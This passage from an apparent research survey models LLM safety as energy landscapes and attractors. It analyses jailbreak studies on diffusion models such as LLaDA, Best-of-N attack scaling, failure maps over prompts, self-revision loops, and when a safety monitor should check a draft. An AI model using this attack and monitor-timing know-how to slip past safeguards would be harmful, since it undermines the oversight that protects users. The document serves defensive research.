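Causin and Marta (2026), in *Mechanisms of speciation in generative Diffusion Models*, analyze speciation using an energy defined as the negative logarithm of the probability density of the noisy data. They show that one energy valley splits symmetrically into two, as earlier work mostly pictured speciation, only if the data have an exact mirror symmetry. Without that symmetry, the typical event is a fold, in which a new minimum appears at some distance from the existing one, together with a saddle, the pass between the two valleys.

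A fold and a symmetric split differ in how the barrier out of the new valley grows as the noise falls. Let η now be the variance of the accumulated noise, and η_c its value when the new valley appears. Below η_c, the barrier grows in proportion to (η_c − η)^(3/2) after a fold, and to (η_c − η)² after a symmetric split. Causin and Marta tested this on two pairs of clothing classes, with 1,000 images per class, and found an exponent of 1.50 for both pairs. When they made the data symmetric by adding a mirror image of every data point, the exponent became 2.00.

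The first new valley did not always separate the classes. For trousers and sneakers, the model's estimated chance that the noisy image came from a sneaker was 26% at one minimum and 82% at the other. For pullovers and coats, which look more alike, the estimated chance of a coat was 60% at one minimum and 40% at the other, because the data had split mainly along some other difference.

Safe and harmful answers are not mirror images, so if a text generator has an energy landscape of this kind, a harmful valley would probably appear beside an existing safe one, or a safe valley beside a harmful one. The barrier around the new valley would start at zero and grow, so a push that succeeded soon after the valley appeared might fail a few steps later. The first split might also be unrelated to safety, separating long answers from short ones, for example.

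Small errors in a trained network can prevent the event. Two of Causin and Marta's networks had overall errors of only 4% to 5%, yet never developed a second valley. Errors shift the event if they lie along the direction in which the valleys separate, while errors of the same size in other directions have almost no effect. These results are for continuous noise, and text would need a separate analysis.

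### Commitment by evidence alone

A masked model's outcome can become fixed without any valleys. The tokens that have appeared are evidence about what kind of answer this is, and the network predicts the remaining tokens accordingly. We can measure this evidence in *nats*, the unit of log-odds with natural logarithms. A token that carries 0.5 nats in favour of safety is about 1.65 times as likely to appear in a safe answer as in a harmful one, so it multiplies the odds of a safe ending by the same factor.

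If a draft starts at even odds, nine such tokens add 4.5 nats and raise the odds of a safe ending to about 90 to 1. Reaching 99 to 1 takes 4.6 nats, or just over nine tokens. Almost every continuation then ends safely, so the draft would look clearly committed in a branching test. But nothing in this process pulls the draft back towards safety. If a draft has odds of 98 to 2, or 3.9 nats, eight tokens that point the other way would remove 4 nats and lower the chance of a safe ending to 47%. Replacing four safe tokens with harmful ones would have the same effect, because each replacement removes half a nat for safety and adds half a nat against it.

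In practice, some tokens in a safe answer will point towards harm. If the tokens are independent and of only two kinds, a strength of 0.5 nats means that 62% point towards safety and 38% towards harm. The lead then grows by about one for every four tokens, so a lead of nine takes about 37 tokens on average. Li, Karan and Chen model solving a mathematics problem as a random walk of this type, and show that the length of the window is proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the difference between each percentage and 50%.

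The speciation criterion can also be stated as an amount of evidence. For two equally common, bell-shaped classes, the evidence in a draft at time t_S favours the draft's own class by 2 nats on average, or odds of about 7 to 1.

Real tokens carry different amounts of evidence. In Yamabe and Sakuma's tests, the first harmful token lowered LLaDA's log-odds of a safe ending by 2.3, and later harmful tokens had a much smaller effect. This may be because the tokens that follow a compliant opening phrase are predictable and add little new information.

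### Early tokens and greedy selection in LLaDA

In *DiffuGuard*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2025) studied how early choices affect the safety of LLaDA's answers, then built a defence on the results. They call the influence of tokens the sampler has already frozen *denoising-path dependence*. When they fixed a short compliant opening in responses to plainly harmful requests, the attack success rate rose by 76.9 percentage points. For jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, they instead fixed the first token as "Sorry" and report a 24.3% reduction in the attack success rate.

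That reduction is hard to interpret because the paper elsewhere reports that LLaDA's success rate on WildJailbreak without any intervention is 23.95%, which can't fall by 24.3 percentage points. Either the figure is a relative reduction or the experiment used different prompts or settings. The two interventions also used different requests, so the sizes of their effects don't show whether compliant or refusing openings have more influence.

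In a second experiment, Li, Nie and colleagues forced "Sorry" into the first position at step 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of a 64-step run. Earlier insertion helped more. Early insertion reduced the attack success rate by about 22.6% more than insertion in the middle of the run. They conclude that early steps have a decisive influence on safety.

Accumulating evidence would produce the same pattern. Suppose a prompt has a 50% chance of a harmful ending, and the token "Sorry" shifts the log-odds by 2 nats towards safety. At the first step, the token lowers the chance of harm to 12%. At a later step, half of the runs might lean towards safety by 4 nats and half towards harm by 4 nats. The same token then lowers the chance of harm from 98% to 88% in the runs leaning towards harm and from 2% to almost zero in the others, so the average falls only from 50% to 44%. The token shifts the log-odds equally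 at both steps, but most outcomes are already settled by the later one.

The rule for choosing which tokens to keep may matter too. Li, Nie and colleagues looked at LLaDA's predictions for the first eight positions during the first three steps. Under jailbreak prompts, one of the network's later layers gave high probabilities to refusal words at some positions and to compliant words at others. LLaDA's usual sampler is greedy, meaning it keeps the most probable predictions. If a compliant word has a probability of 60% at one position and a refusal word 55% at another, a greedy sampler that keeps one token always keeps the compliant word, while a sampler that picks between the two positions at random keeps the refusal word half of the time.

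The table compares greedy and random selection. The first four rows give attack success rates, and the last gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Test | LLaDA, greedy | LLaDA, random | Dream, greedy | Dream, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak prompts | 24.0% | 20.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Automatically optimized prompts | 39.2% | 29.6% | 0% | 0% |
| First attack on the starting draft | 93.7% | 88.7% | 99.2% | 96.4% |
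| Second attack on the starting draft | 98.7% | 96.0% | 99.2% | 79.2% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 74.7% | 63.9% | 77.5% | 70.6% |

Random selection never made the models less safe in these tests, but most of the gains were small, and LLaDA lost almost 11 points of accuracy in mathematics. *DiffuGuard* reports an effect of about 10.3% on WildJailbreak in its introduction, but the results in the table show a difference of 3.3 percentage points, or 14% of the original rate. Greedy selection probably contributes to harmful answers, but it explains only a small part of LLaDA's vulnerability.

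### What the timing means for monitoring

Before the window opens, h is about the same in every run on a prompt, so no one could predict which runs will end in harm, even from a perfect reading of the draft. After the window closes, the draft shows the outcome, so the best time for a single check is just after it closes, while the sampler still has the most masks left to fill.

If the outcome is fixed after ten tokens, an ordinary safety classifier has hardly any text to judge, so the monitor has to use the network's predictions for the masked positions or its internal activations. If the outcome is fixed late, a monitor that reads only the first few steps will pass answers that turn harmful afterwards. Developers deciding where to place a check should measure when the outcome is fixed on many individual prompts, because an average curve can hide sudden jumps.

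A fixed outcome can still be unstable, meaning that interfering with the draft could change it. The branching test only shows what happens without interference. For example, two drafts can each have a 99% chance of a safe ending, even if the evidence in one is spread over twenty tokens and the other depends almost entirely on an opening "Sorry". The test gives the same result for both, but replacing that one word could turn the second draft towards harm.

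## Testing what adversarial context does to the dynamics

Adversarial context can turn a refusal into a harmful answer in two ways. It can push the draft over the barrier between a safe basin and a harmful one without changing the landscape. Or it can reshape the landscape so that the safe basin shrinks or disappears, and refinement itself moves the draft towards harm. As a defence, more refinement steps can return the draft to the safe basin if the push fell short of the barrier, but if no safe basin is left, they only move the draft further towards harm.

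### A tilted double well

Both effects appear in a system whose draft is a single number x, with the energy

V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 + hx.

Safe answers lie near x = 1 and harmful ones near x = −1, and h is the strength of the adversarial context. The draft moves downhill at a speed equal to the slope, so dx/dt = x − x³ − h. Without context, the two valleys have an energy of −0.25 and the ridge between them, at x = 0, has an energy of 0. The barrier is therefore 0.25 in both directions. A positive h tilts the curve towards harm:

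| h | Safe valley | Ridge | Distance from valley to ridge | Barrier out of the safe valley | Barrier out of the harmful valley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | none | none | – | – | only valley left |

The valleys and the ridge are the points where x³ − x + h = 0. As h grows, the safe valley and the ridge move closer until they meet at x = 1/√3, when h = 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. Above that value of h, every draft rolls to the harmful side.

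A push changes x but not h. With h = 0, a draft pushed from 1 to 0.3 returns to 1, and one pushed to −0.3 ends at −1. Reshaping changes h instead. If it raises h to 0.2, a draft in the safe valley moves only slightly, to 0.88, and its answer might look as safe as before. But a push of 0.7 now takes the draft over the ridge, whereas without the context it would have returned to the safe valley. Reshaping also makes random noise more likely to carry the draft over the ridge. With noise of strength 0.05, the crossing rate is roughly proportional to exp(−barrier/0.05), so lowering the barrier from 0.25 to 0.08 raises the rate about 30-fold.

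However, a masked model's first draft contains no words, so it does not start in the safe valley and may lie close to the ridge. A draft that starts at x = 0.1 moves to the safe side when h = 0 but to the harmful side when h = 0.2, because the ridge has moved past it. The safe valley still exists at h = 0.2, and a draft that already held part of a refusal might stay there. A successful attack therefore doesn't prove that the safe valley has disappeared.

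A run can end safely even when the safe basin has disappeared. At h = 0.4 there is no safe valley, but the curve is almost flat near x = 0.58, so a draft starting at x = 1 takes about 17 units of time to reach 0, compared with 1.4 at h = 1. If generation stops after 10 units, the draft at h = 0.4 is still at about x = 0.55 and counts as safe, though a longer run would have ended in harm.

### Fixed text as a constraint

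Harmful text that stays fixed inside a draft acts on the other positions like a tilt, although it looks like a push. The four-unit Hopfield network shows this exactly. It stores the pattern (+,+,−,−) with an energy of −6, and the barrier to the inverted pattern is 8. Suppose a tester freezes the first unit at −. The three energy terms that contain this unit then depend on only one free unit each, and they add up to s₂ − s₃ − s₄. This sum is linear in the free units, as the tilt term hx is linear in x in the double well.

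The other three units can still hold their stored values, but that state's energy is now 0 and the barrier to leaving it has fallen to 2, while the barrier in the opposite direction is still 8. If the tester freezes a second unit at the wrong value, the safe state disappears. The two free units then each receive a sum with the wrong sign, so both flip regardless of which updates first.

Because LLaDA freezes its tokens, the tests that put harmful tokens into its drafts measured the effect of a lasting constraint rather than a one-time perturbation. In a model with revisable tokens, the tester can compare the two directly by inserting the harmful words once in one set of runs and restoring them after every step in another. If drafts recover from the single insertion but not from the repeated one, the model has a safe basin that the constraint overrides. If they recover from neither, either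 the single insertion was enough to move them out of the safe basin or the model didn't have one.

### Swapping the context in the middle of a run

A masked model starts from the same masks whatever the prompt, so text in the prompt at first changes only the update rule. By the middle of the run, it has changed the draft too, and either the prompt or the draft could be keeping the answer harmful.

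An adversarial context might keep early drafts out of a safe basin, or it might shrink or remove the basin itself. To tell which, a tester can run the same request with and without the adversarial context, save a draft from each run at the same step, and finish each draft under the other context. Anyone running LLaDA can do this because it processes the prompt afresh at every step. Suppose the clean draft ends safely 98% of the time under the clean prompt, and the attacked draft 10% of the time under the adversarial prompt. If the clean draft still ends safely 90% of the time after the adversarial context is added, a safe basin exists under that context and the attack works by keeping early drafts out of it. If the figure drops to 20%, the context can overturn a draft that was already safe, which suggests that the basin is very small or absent. Adding a few harmful tokens to the clean draft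 would show how much of the basin is left.

The reverse swap, in which the tester removes the context from the attacked run, tests for *hysteresis*, meaning that a system's present state depends on its past conditions as well as its current ones. In the double well, slowly raising h from 0 to 0.5 moves the draft from the safe valley to the harmful one. When h returns to 0, the draft stays in the harmful valley, at −1. At h = 0.2, the draft is at 0.88 while h is rising but at −1.09 while h is falling. Returning it to the safe valley takes a tilt of more than 0.385 in the opposite direction. If h rises only to 0.2 before falling back to 0, a draft that started in the safe valley returns to 1.

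If the draft stays harmful after the tester removes the adversarial context, the original landscape probably has a harmful basin and the draft is inside it. This doesn't show whether the context pushed the draft there or temporarily tilted the landscape, since both can leave the draft in the same place. If the draft becomes safe again, either the harmful answer depended on the context or the tester removed the context before the draft had crossed the ridge.

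Other mechanisms can look like hysteresis. In LLaDA, some persistence is built in because frozen harmful tokens remain after the prompt has changed. In DiffusionGemma, the tester would have to reset the summary of previous predictions along with the prompt. Slow recovery can also be mistaken for a second basin. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) gave agents an explicit mood score and measured hysteresis as the area between the falling and recovering parts of its curve. The area was zero for an agent with no stored state, 4.36 with simple smoothing, and 21.19 with the most inertia. But a smoothed score has only one resting value for any given input, and its lag alone produces an area above zero. Waiting longer after removing the context would distinguish slow recovery from a second basin, because a system that is only slow will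 eventually recover. A sampler that holds the share of masks constant for many steps would allow time for this.

### Attacks on LLaDA and structured context

No one has published an experiment that makes these swaps in a diffusion language model, so the evidence on attacks through the prompt is indirect. To support their idea that denoising suppresses unsafe text, He and colleagues report that one optimized attack succeeded on 16% of requests against LLaDA-1.5 and about 50% against the left-to-right model Llama-3-8B.

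The comparison is a weak test of that idea. He and colleagues made LLaDA-1.5 write strictly from left to right to put the models on an equal footing, but this removed the flexible order that distinguishes masked diffusion. They also took the 50% figure from another group's paper, and the two models had different safety training. The gap is too large to be chance, since the standard error of 16% on 100 requests is under 4 points, but differences in procedure could account for much of it. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check looked only for refusal phrases, and 50% of the time when a language model judged the answers.

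Other results from He and colleagues also make it doubtful that denoising causes the low success rates. LLaDA gave harmful answers to 22% of HarmBench's 400 requests when they were unmodified, but to only 8% under one automated attack on the prompt. If denoising had only cancelled the attack's influence, the rate should have returned to about 22%. The much lower rate suggests that the attack garbled the requests or changed their meaning. Some attacks designed for left-to-right models may therefore fail on LLaDA because they are badly suited to it, whether or not it has a wide safe basin.

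Placing a request inside a benign structure was much more effective. On LLaDA, one such attack succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 9% without the structure. The safety distance, which relies on a list of refusal phrases, fell during denoising for most attacks on LLaDA-1.5 but stayed high when the request was placed inside a benign structure.

This fits reshaping better than pushing, because the structure is present at every step and nobody altered the draft. It doesn't show whether the safe basin disappeared or just stopped including the all-mask starting point. The distance may not reflect safety here, since a model filling in a structure is unlikely to apologize, whether or not the content is harmful. The same attack succeeded about equally often on LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5 (63% and 64%), yet the distance fell on LLaDA. A better test would combine the structured prompt with a draft that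 already contains part of a refusal. If most such drafts ended safely, the safe basin would still exist under the structured prompt.

### When a meaning returns but the refusal does not

Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, found a case in which removing the apparent cause of a failure only partly restored safety. They gave Qwen3.5-VL-27B, a left-to-right model, 108 sets of three messages. In each set, one message stated a harmful claim, one put the same claim as a question, and one followed that question with "Yes". The question removes the message's commitment to the claim, and the "Yes" restores it. The model refused 32 of the direct statements, 9 of the questions and 21 of the affirmed questions, so restoring the commitment recovered only about half of the lost refusals.

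To find out why, Xu and colleagues selected the 13 sets in which the model refused the direct statement but neither of the other two versions. In all 13, the model's output for the affirmed question endorsed the original claim. They then ran the model on the affirmed question again, replacing the activations at layer 52 for the last 21 prompt positions with those from the direct statement. The model refused in 12 of the 13.

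That number is less surprising than it looks, because from layer 52 onwards the model was mostly using the direct statement's activations. Xu and colleagues learned more by separating the difference between the two sets of activations into two parts. The part along the shift from statement to question restored refusal in 11 cases, while the remainder restored it in none. In 105 further samples, turning the statement into a question usually weakened an internal refusal signal, and the affirmation recovered 63% of the drop. A fixed correction, averaged over the 13 cases, restored refusal in 11 of 15 new ones but also made the model refuse 2 of 26 harmless requests. These are small, selected samples from one model.

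The sequence is better described as two effects that don't cancel out than as hysteresis. Phrasing the statement as a question reduces refusal, and adding "Yes" restores the meaning without restoring refusal. Hysteresis would require the final conditions to be the same as the first, but here the text is different. The model also reads each version separately and carries nothing over from the others. A fixed scoring rule with no memory would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model refuses when a score reaches 5, the statement scores 6, phrasing it as a question subtracts 3, and "Yes" adds 1. The model would refuse the statement but not the affirmed question, which scores 4.

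Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, came closer to testing hysteresis by strengthening the output of a single neuron while a left-to-right model was writing and then removing that influence. In Llama-3.1-8B, this made the model multiply where it should have added, and in Qwen3-4B it switched the language from English to Chinese. After Liu removed the influence, multiplication continued in 8% to 33% of cases and Chinese in 83% to 100%.

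When Liu started the model with a Chinese opening and did not intervene on the neuron, it continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts, compared with none when the opening was ordinary. Liu concludes that the Chinese persists because of the generated text, not because of "a neuron-held bistable state".

Persistence through text matters more to the attractor claim than this conclusion suggests. A diffusion model's state is mainly its draft, so a harmful basin would consist of text that leads the model to produce more text of the same kind. But Qwen3-4B could not overwrite its Chinese words, so they stayed in place and constrained everything after them. Repeating the experiment on a model that can revise its tokens would show whether the text persists when the model is free to replace it.

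### A barrier model of repeated attempts

Another way to look for barriers is to count how often a model crosses them by chance. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reported that when an attacker tries many random variations of a request, success grows with the number of attempts roughly as a power law. Marco Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, explains this growth with a model borrowed from the physics of glasses, in which particles escape from traps of random depth. (He is not the Biroli of the speciation study.) The probability that one response to one variation is harmful is

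p = min(1, exp(−α − η/T)),

where T is the sampling temperature. The fixed barrier α belongs to the request. Biroli calls it entropic, meaning that it reflects how few routes lead to a harmful answer, as with a narrow gate that is no easier to find at a higher temperature. The barrier η belongs to the particular variation, and a higher temperature makes it easier to cross.

For example, if α = 2 and η = 3, the escape probability at T = 1 is e⁻⁵, or 0.67%. At T = 0.5 it is e⁻⁸, or 0.034%, which is 20 times smaller. If the whole barrier depended on temperature, the probability at T = 0.5 would be e⁻¹⁰, or 0.0045%.

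The barrier η varies randomly across variations of a request, following an exponential distribution with mean 1/β. Many variations therefore have almost no temperature-dependent barrier, which limits how much lowering the temperature can reduce escapes. The average escape probability over all variations is e^(−α) βT/(1 + βT). With α = 1.81 and β = 0.41, typical values for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, this probability is 4.7% at T = 1 and 2.8% at T = 0.5.

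Five numbers describe how α and β vary across requests: the average and spread of α, the average and spread of log β, and the correlation between α and log β. Biroli fitted them to five left-to-right models. The last column gives a typical height for the temperature-dependent barrier, calculated from the average log β.

| Model | α, average | α, spread | log β, average | log β, spread | Correlation | Typical 1/β |
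|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before safety training | 0.56 | 0.25 | 2.03 | 0.84 | −0.33 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2.14 | 1.29 | −2.09 | 1.11 | −0.22 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1.81 | 0.63 | −0.90 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.72 | −1.97 | 1.76 | −0.52 | 7.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2.68 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.36 | −0.46 | 0.40 |

The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B has much higher fixed and temperature-dependent barriers than the base model. Gemma seems to rely on the fixed barrier and Llama on the temperature-dependent one. However, Biroli adjusted the strength of the variations for each model to make their success rates similar, so the table can't be used to rank the models by safety.

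### Power laws and their rivals

Biroli fitted the two Qwen instruction-tuned models on 400 requests, with 100 variations of each and 300 responses per variation. He then predicted the share of requests that would survive up to 10,000 variations and checked the predictions against a separate run. The predictions were off by a factor of about 1.2 on average for both models.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rival law that does not involve barriers. It assumes that success rates per attempt vary across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1. The share of requests for which no attempt has succeeded after N tries then falls as a fixed power of N. The paper's own tests used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with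 an average error of 1.66 percentage points. On Biroli's data, the law was off by a factor of about 1.7 for the smaller Qwen model and 1.9 for the larger one.

The comparison is more convincing on the larger model, because on the smaller one the two laws separate only where survival has fallen below 0.1%, which is less than one request out of 400. Biroli's law still had the smaller error on both models with a second judge, and when both judges had to agree. The data are also evidence against a fixed power, since the measured exponent on the larger model rose from 0.33 at 30 variations to 0.89 at 3,000.

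In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) propose that adversarial text reshapes the dynamics by acting as a bias that gives more weight to unsafe basins. The definition of an unsafe answer stays the same. Under a weak bias, some requests remain almost perfectly safe, and survival falls as a power law. Under a strong bias, even the safest request has some minimum chance of failure, which adds an exponential factor to the power law, so survival eventually falls exponentially. The basins belong to an idealized energy model with only two possible tokens, and the researchers did not measure any in a real language model.

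Biroli attributes the exponential part in his own data to the limited number of requests. Once all the easier requests have failed, the survival curve depends on the hardest one, whose chance of surviving N attempts is (1 − p)^N. When he took random subsets of the 400 requests, the exponential part began later in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

None of these curves can show that barriers exist, because differences between requests are enough to produce the same curves. Suppose half of the requests fail on 10% of attempts and half fail on 0.1%. About 45% of all requests will have no failures after 100 attempts, and about 18% will have none after 1,000. The curve flattens because the requests most likely to fail have already failed, whatever happens inside the model.

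In Biroli's formula, only η depends on the temperature T, which allows a more specific test. Using data from T = 1, he predicted escape rates for the smaller Qwen model at four other temperatures. His errors were between a seventh and a quarter as large as those of a formula in which the whole barrier depends on temperature. But a single random choice between two tokens can produce the same dependence on temperature. If a refusal token scores 3 points higher than a compliant one, the odds of choosing the compliant token are e^(−3/T), even though no ridge lies between them. So the results support the formula's treatment of temperature more than its picture of two basins.

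Biroli also tested whether the variation determines the height of the barrier. He trained a probe to predict, from the model's activations after reading a variation, how often the model would respond harmfully. He then made very small changes to the random variations that shifted the probe's reading by about one standard deviation. The harmful rate rose from 5.6% to 16.4% in one direction and fell to 2.2% in the other, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Changing the activations directly by the same amount had about a thirtieth of the effect on the log-probability of harm.

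In the double-well model, the variation reshapes the landscape and the randomness of sampling pushes the system across it. The context also appears to lower the barrier, so the barrier is not entirely fixed. On the smaller Qwen model, its average fell from 5.0 with the weakest variations to 1.7 at the strength used in the main experiment.

The absolute barrier heights depend heavily on the judge. In a sample that Biroli labelled himself, only 14% of the responses his main judge had flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for the second judge. Many of the apparent escapes in the main fit were therefore false alarms. The second judge's labels raised the smaller Qwen model's average effective barrier, which combines α and η, from 3.1 to 6.5.

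More importantly, none of these models refines a draft, and the experiment counts escapes from safety but not returns to it. An equivalent study of a diffusion model would start some drafts as safe and others as harmful, vary the temperature, and count crossings in both directions. In the double well, tilting towards harm lowers the barrier to leaving the safe valley and raises the barrier to leaving the harmful one, so escapes should become more frequent and returns rarer.

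### Maps of failures over prompts

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "attraction basin" in a different sense. It sorts prompts into a grid of 625 cells by how indirectly each prompt is worded and how much authority it claims. A search algorithm fills each cell with the prompt that draws the most harmful response it can find. Two language models score the responses from 0 to 1, and a basin is a group of adjoining cells with scores above 0.5.

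On Llama-3-8B, 370 of the 394 filled cells scored above 0.5. On GPT-OSS-20B, 146 of 227 did, in a patchy arrangement, and on GPT-5-Mini none did. These maps can show developers which kinds of prompt need attention, but each cell shows the worst response the search found there, which may be far from typical.

The model answers each prompt once, and nothing in the experiment moves towards an attractor. A high score in one cell does not draw neighbouring prompts towards it. In the double well, such a map would record where the draft ends for different values of h. It could show a large harmful region even if the energy had a single valley that shifted smoothly from safe to harmful as h increased.

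Munshi and colleagues also argue that no defence that changes prompts smoothly can remove a sufficiently deep basin without affecting safe prompts. They tested three such defences on Llama-3-8B, and with each, about 90% of the filled cells still scored above 0.5. With the strongest defence, though, the search filled far fewer cells, and the number scoring above 0.5 fell from 370 to about 107, so the region of failure shrank considerably. These percentages and counts do not measure recovery. Measuring recovery would require starting different drafts under the same prompt.

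## Running the tests on models that revise their own text

In a self-revision loop, a model repeatedly rewrites its own answer. The loop applies the same rule in every round, freezes no tokens and can run for as long as the tester likes, so it fits the textbook definition of an attractor better than a diffusion sampler does. Self-revision loops also run on ordinary left-to-right models, so there are many more experiments on them than on diffusion samplers.

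### Fixed points, cycles and drift

One round of revision turns a text T into P(T), and the loop applies P to each new result. The text may reach a fixed point, where P(T) = T, cycle through the same few versions, or drift, changing without returning to an earlier version. With random sampling, P can give different results for the same text, so real loops follow these patterns only approximately.

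*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) found that when models repeatedly rewrote their own prompts, Claude's prompts stabilized within a few rounds, while those of Grok-4, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to get longer.

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase English texts for 15 rounds, and repeated the test in Chinese with four of the models. In each round, the model wrote ten paraphrases and the program passed the most probable one to the next round. The texts tended to settle into a cycle of two, in which each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds earlier. In one example, GPT-4o-mini switched from "In this way" to "In this manner" and back, and made similar swaps in the rest of the sentence.

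The researchers measured how closely the text repeated every two rounds. The score was 1 minus the average edit distance between each text and the one two rounds before, so exact repetition scores 1. On English sentences, Llama-3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. Text that stopped changing would also score 1, but comparing every pair of rounds showed a cycle, in which odd rounds resembled each other and so did even rounds.

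The cycle was hard to break:

- **Prompts:** Choosing one of four prompts at random in each round did not remove it. A prompt that demanded more varied grammar lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.67.
- **Models:** The cycle survived when four models took turns.
- **Temperature:** Higher temperatures made the paraphrases differ more, but the cycle remained until the text turned into nonsense.
- **Edits:** Changing 5% of the text after every round lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73 with synonyms, 0.66 with insertions and deletions, and 0.62 with swapped words.

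The last test makes a new edit to the text in every round, and these edits probably account for some of the drop themselves. To measure a basin of attraction, one would edit the text once and check whether it returned to the same cycle.

The instruction to paraphrase largely explains the cycle. A paraphrase has to differ from its source, so no text can be a fixed point, and the most probable rewording of a paraphrase is often the text it came from. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous paraphrase and required the new one to differ from both, the cycle's length grew to three.

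Paraphrasing is supposed to preserve meaning, so a harmful text could settle into a cycle just as firmly as a refusal. Stable wording is no evidence of safety, and a safety test needs a revision loop that can change the meaning.

### Measuring the pull on a property of the text

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) also used looser instructions in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They passed 20 texts through chains of 50 steps, telling the model to rephrase each text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They ran every chain five times and measured toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length at each step.

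The tests locate an attractor by fitting a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its initial value. If the line has intercept I and slope s, the attractor lies at I/(1 − s) and its strength is 1 − s. For example, if I is 0.01 and s is 0.1 for toxicity, a text that starts at 0.8 falls to 0.09 after 50 steps and 0.019 after 100, and then approaches the attractor at about 0.011.

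Toxicity quickly fell to nearly zero and had the strongest attractors of the four properties. Looser instructions also produced stronger attraction. These results are encouraging, but the toxicity classifier detects rude or disrespectful language, so politely worded harmful instructions could score close to zero. A chain that continues a text may also score low because it has moved on to another subject.

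Fitting a straight line can't reveal two attractors, which is the case that matters for the safety question. Suppose the starting values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and every text below 0.5 ends at 0 while every text above it ends at 1. The best-fitting line has a slope of 1.5, but the method only counts an attractor when the slope is between −1 and 1, so it would find none. This problem may have affected the results for positivity, where the Llama models' texts split into two groups.

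### The two-state test

For safety, the tester can start some loops from safe drafts and others from unsafe ones, and count how often each kind turns into the other. Let a be the share of safe drafts that one round spoils and b the share of unsafe drafts that it repairs. If a share u of the drafts is unsafe now, the share after the next round is

a + (1 − a − b)u.

This is the same kind of straight line, with intercept a and slope 1 − a − b, so the long-run unsafe share is a/(a + b). If each round repairs 40% of unsafe drafts and makes 2% of safe ones unsafe, the long-run share is 0.02/0.42, or 4.8%. If both rates are 10%, it is 50%. The table shows the unsafe share after different numbers of rounds.

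| Repaired and spoiled per round | Starting drafts | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 2% | all unsafe | 60% | 11% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| 40% and 2% | all safe | 2% | 4.4% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| 10% and 10% | all unsafe | 90% | 66% | 55% | 50% |
| 10% and 10% | all safe | 10% | 34% | 45% | 50% |

Whether revision helps depends on how often the model gives unsafe answers before revising. With the first pair of rates, revision improves a model that starts at 20% unsafe answers but worsens one that starts at 1%. Estimating how often revision turns safe drafts unsafe also requires a large sample. If 2 out of 100 safe drafts turn unsafe, moving that rate one standard error either way gives a long-run share of unsafe answers from about 1.5% to 8%. With 20 out of 1,000, the range is 3.8% to 5.7%.

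The share of drafts that are *currently* safe can rise from round to round without violating the martingale property, which concerns the chance that the *final* draft is safe. If a ten-round loop starts from an unsafe draft, that chance is 94.8% at the start, and its average stays at 94.8% throughout.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, used the same equation for correct and incorrect answers. They estimated the rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the results across eight models and eight sets of ordinary tasks. Loops that started at different accuracies also ended at the same level, as the equation predicts. They did not test safety.

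### Why a good long-run share is not enough

The long-run share of unsafe drafts depends only on the ratio of the two rates. It would also be 4.8% if each round repaired 0.4% of unsafe drafts and spoiled 0.02% of safe ones. But an unsafe draft would stay unsafe for 250 rounds on average, and 96% of the drafts that started unsafe would still be unsafe after ten rounds, so such a loop would have almost no pull towards safety over any practical number of rounds.

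A high repair rate doesn't show that safe behavior is an attractor either, because the two labels don't measure how harmful a draft is. A model might reject an openly harmful draft but leave one harmful sentence in an otherwise good answer. It would then repair large disturbances and keep small ones, which is the opposite of what an attractor does. The tester therefore has to vary the amount of harmful text, as in the experiments on diffusion drafts. The tester can also check how often the model answers safely when it gets the request without a draft, because a model that ignores the draft and starts again would have a high repair rate for reasons unrelated to the draft.

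The equation also assumes that the next label depends only on the current one. Differences between requests break this assumption. Suppose every answer starts unsafe, and the model repairs 40% of the answers in the first round, never repairs the others and spoils nothing. The repair rate measured in the first round is 40%, but the unsafe share stays at 60% after that.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues argue that the rates don't depend on the round because the model sees only its latest answer. That makes the text memoryless, but not the label of correct or incorrect, since a correct answer in round five may be clearer and harder to overturn than one in round one. *MarkovScale* (2026) also applies the memoryless assumption only to whether an answer is correct, and relies on tests to show that its predictions are accurate enough.

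Many loops also keep earlier drafts in the prompt, and the longer cycle in the paraphrasing study shows that this can change the dynamics. A simple check is to compare drafts that have been safe for one round with drafts that have been safe for five. If the five-round drafts turn unsafe less often, the two-state equation needs more states.

### Whether self-critique makes answers safer

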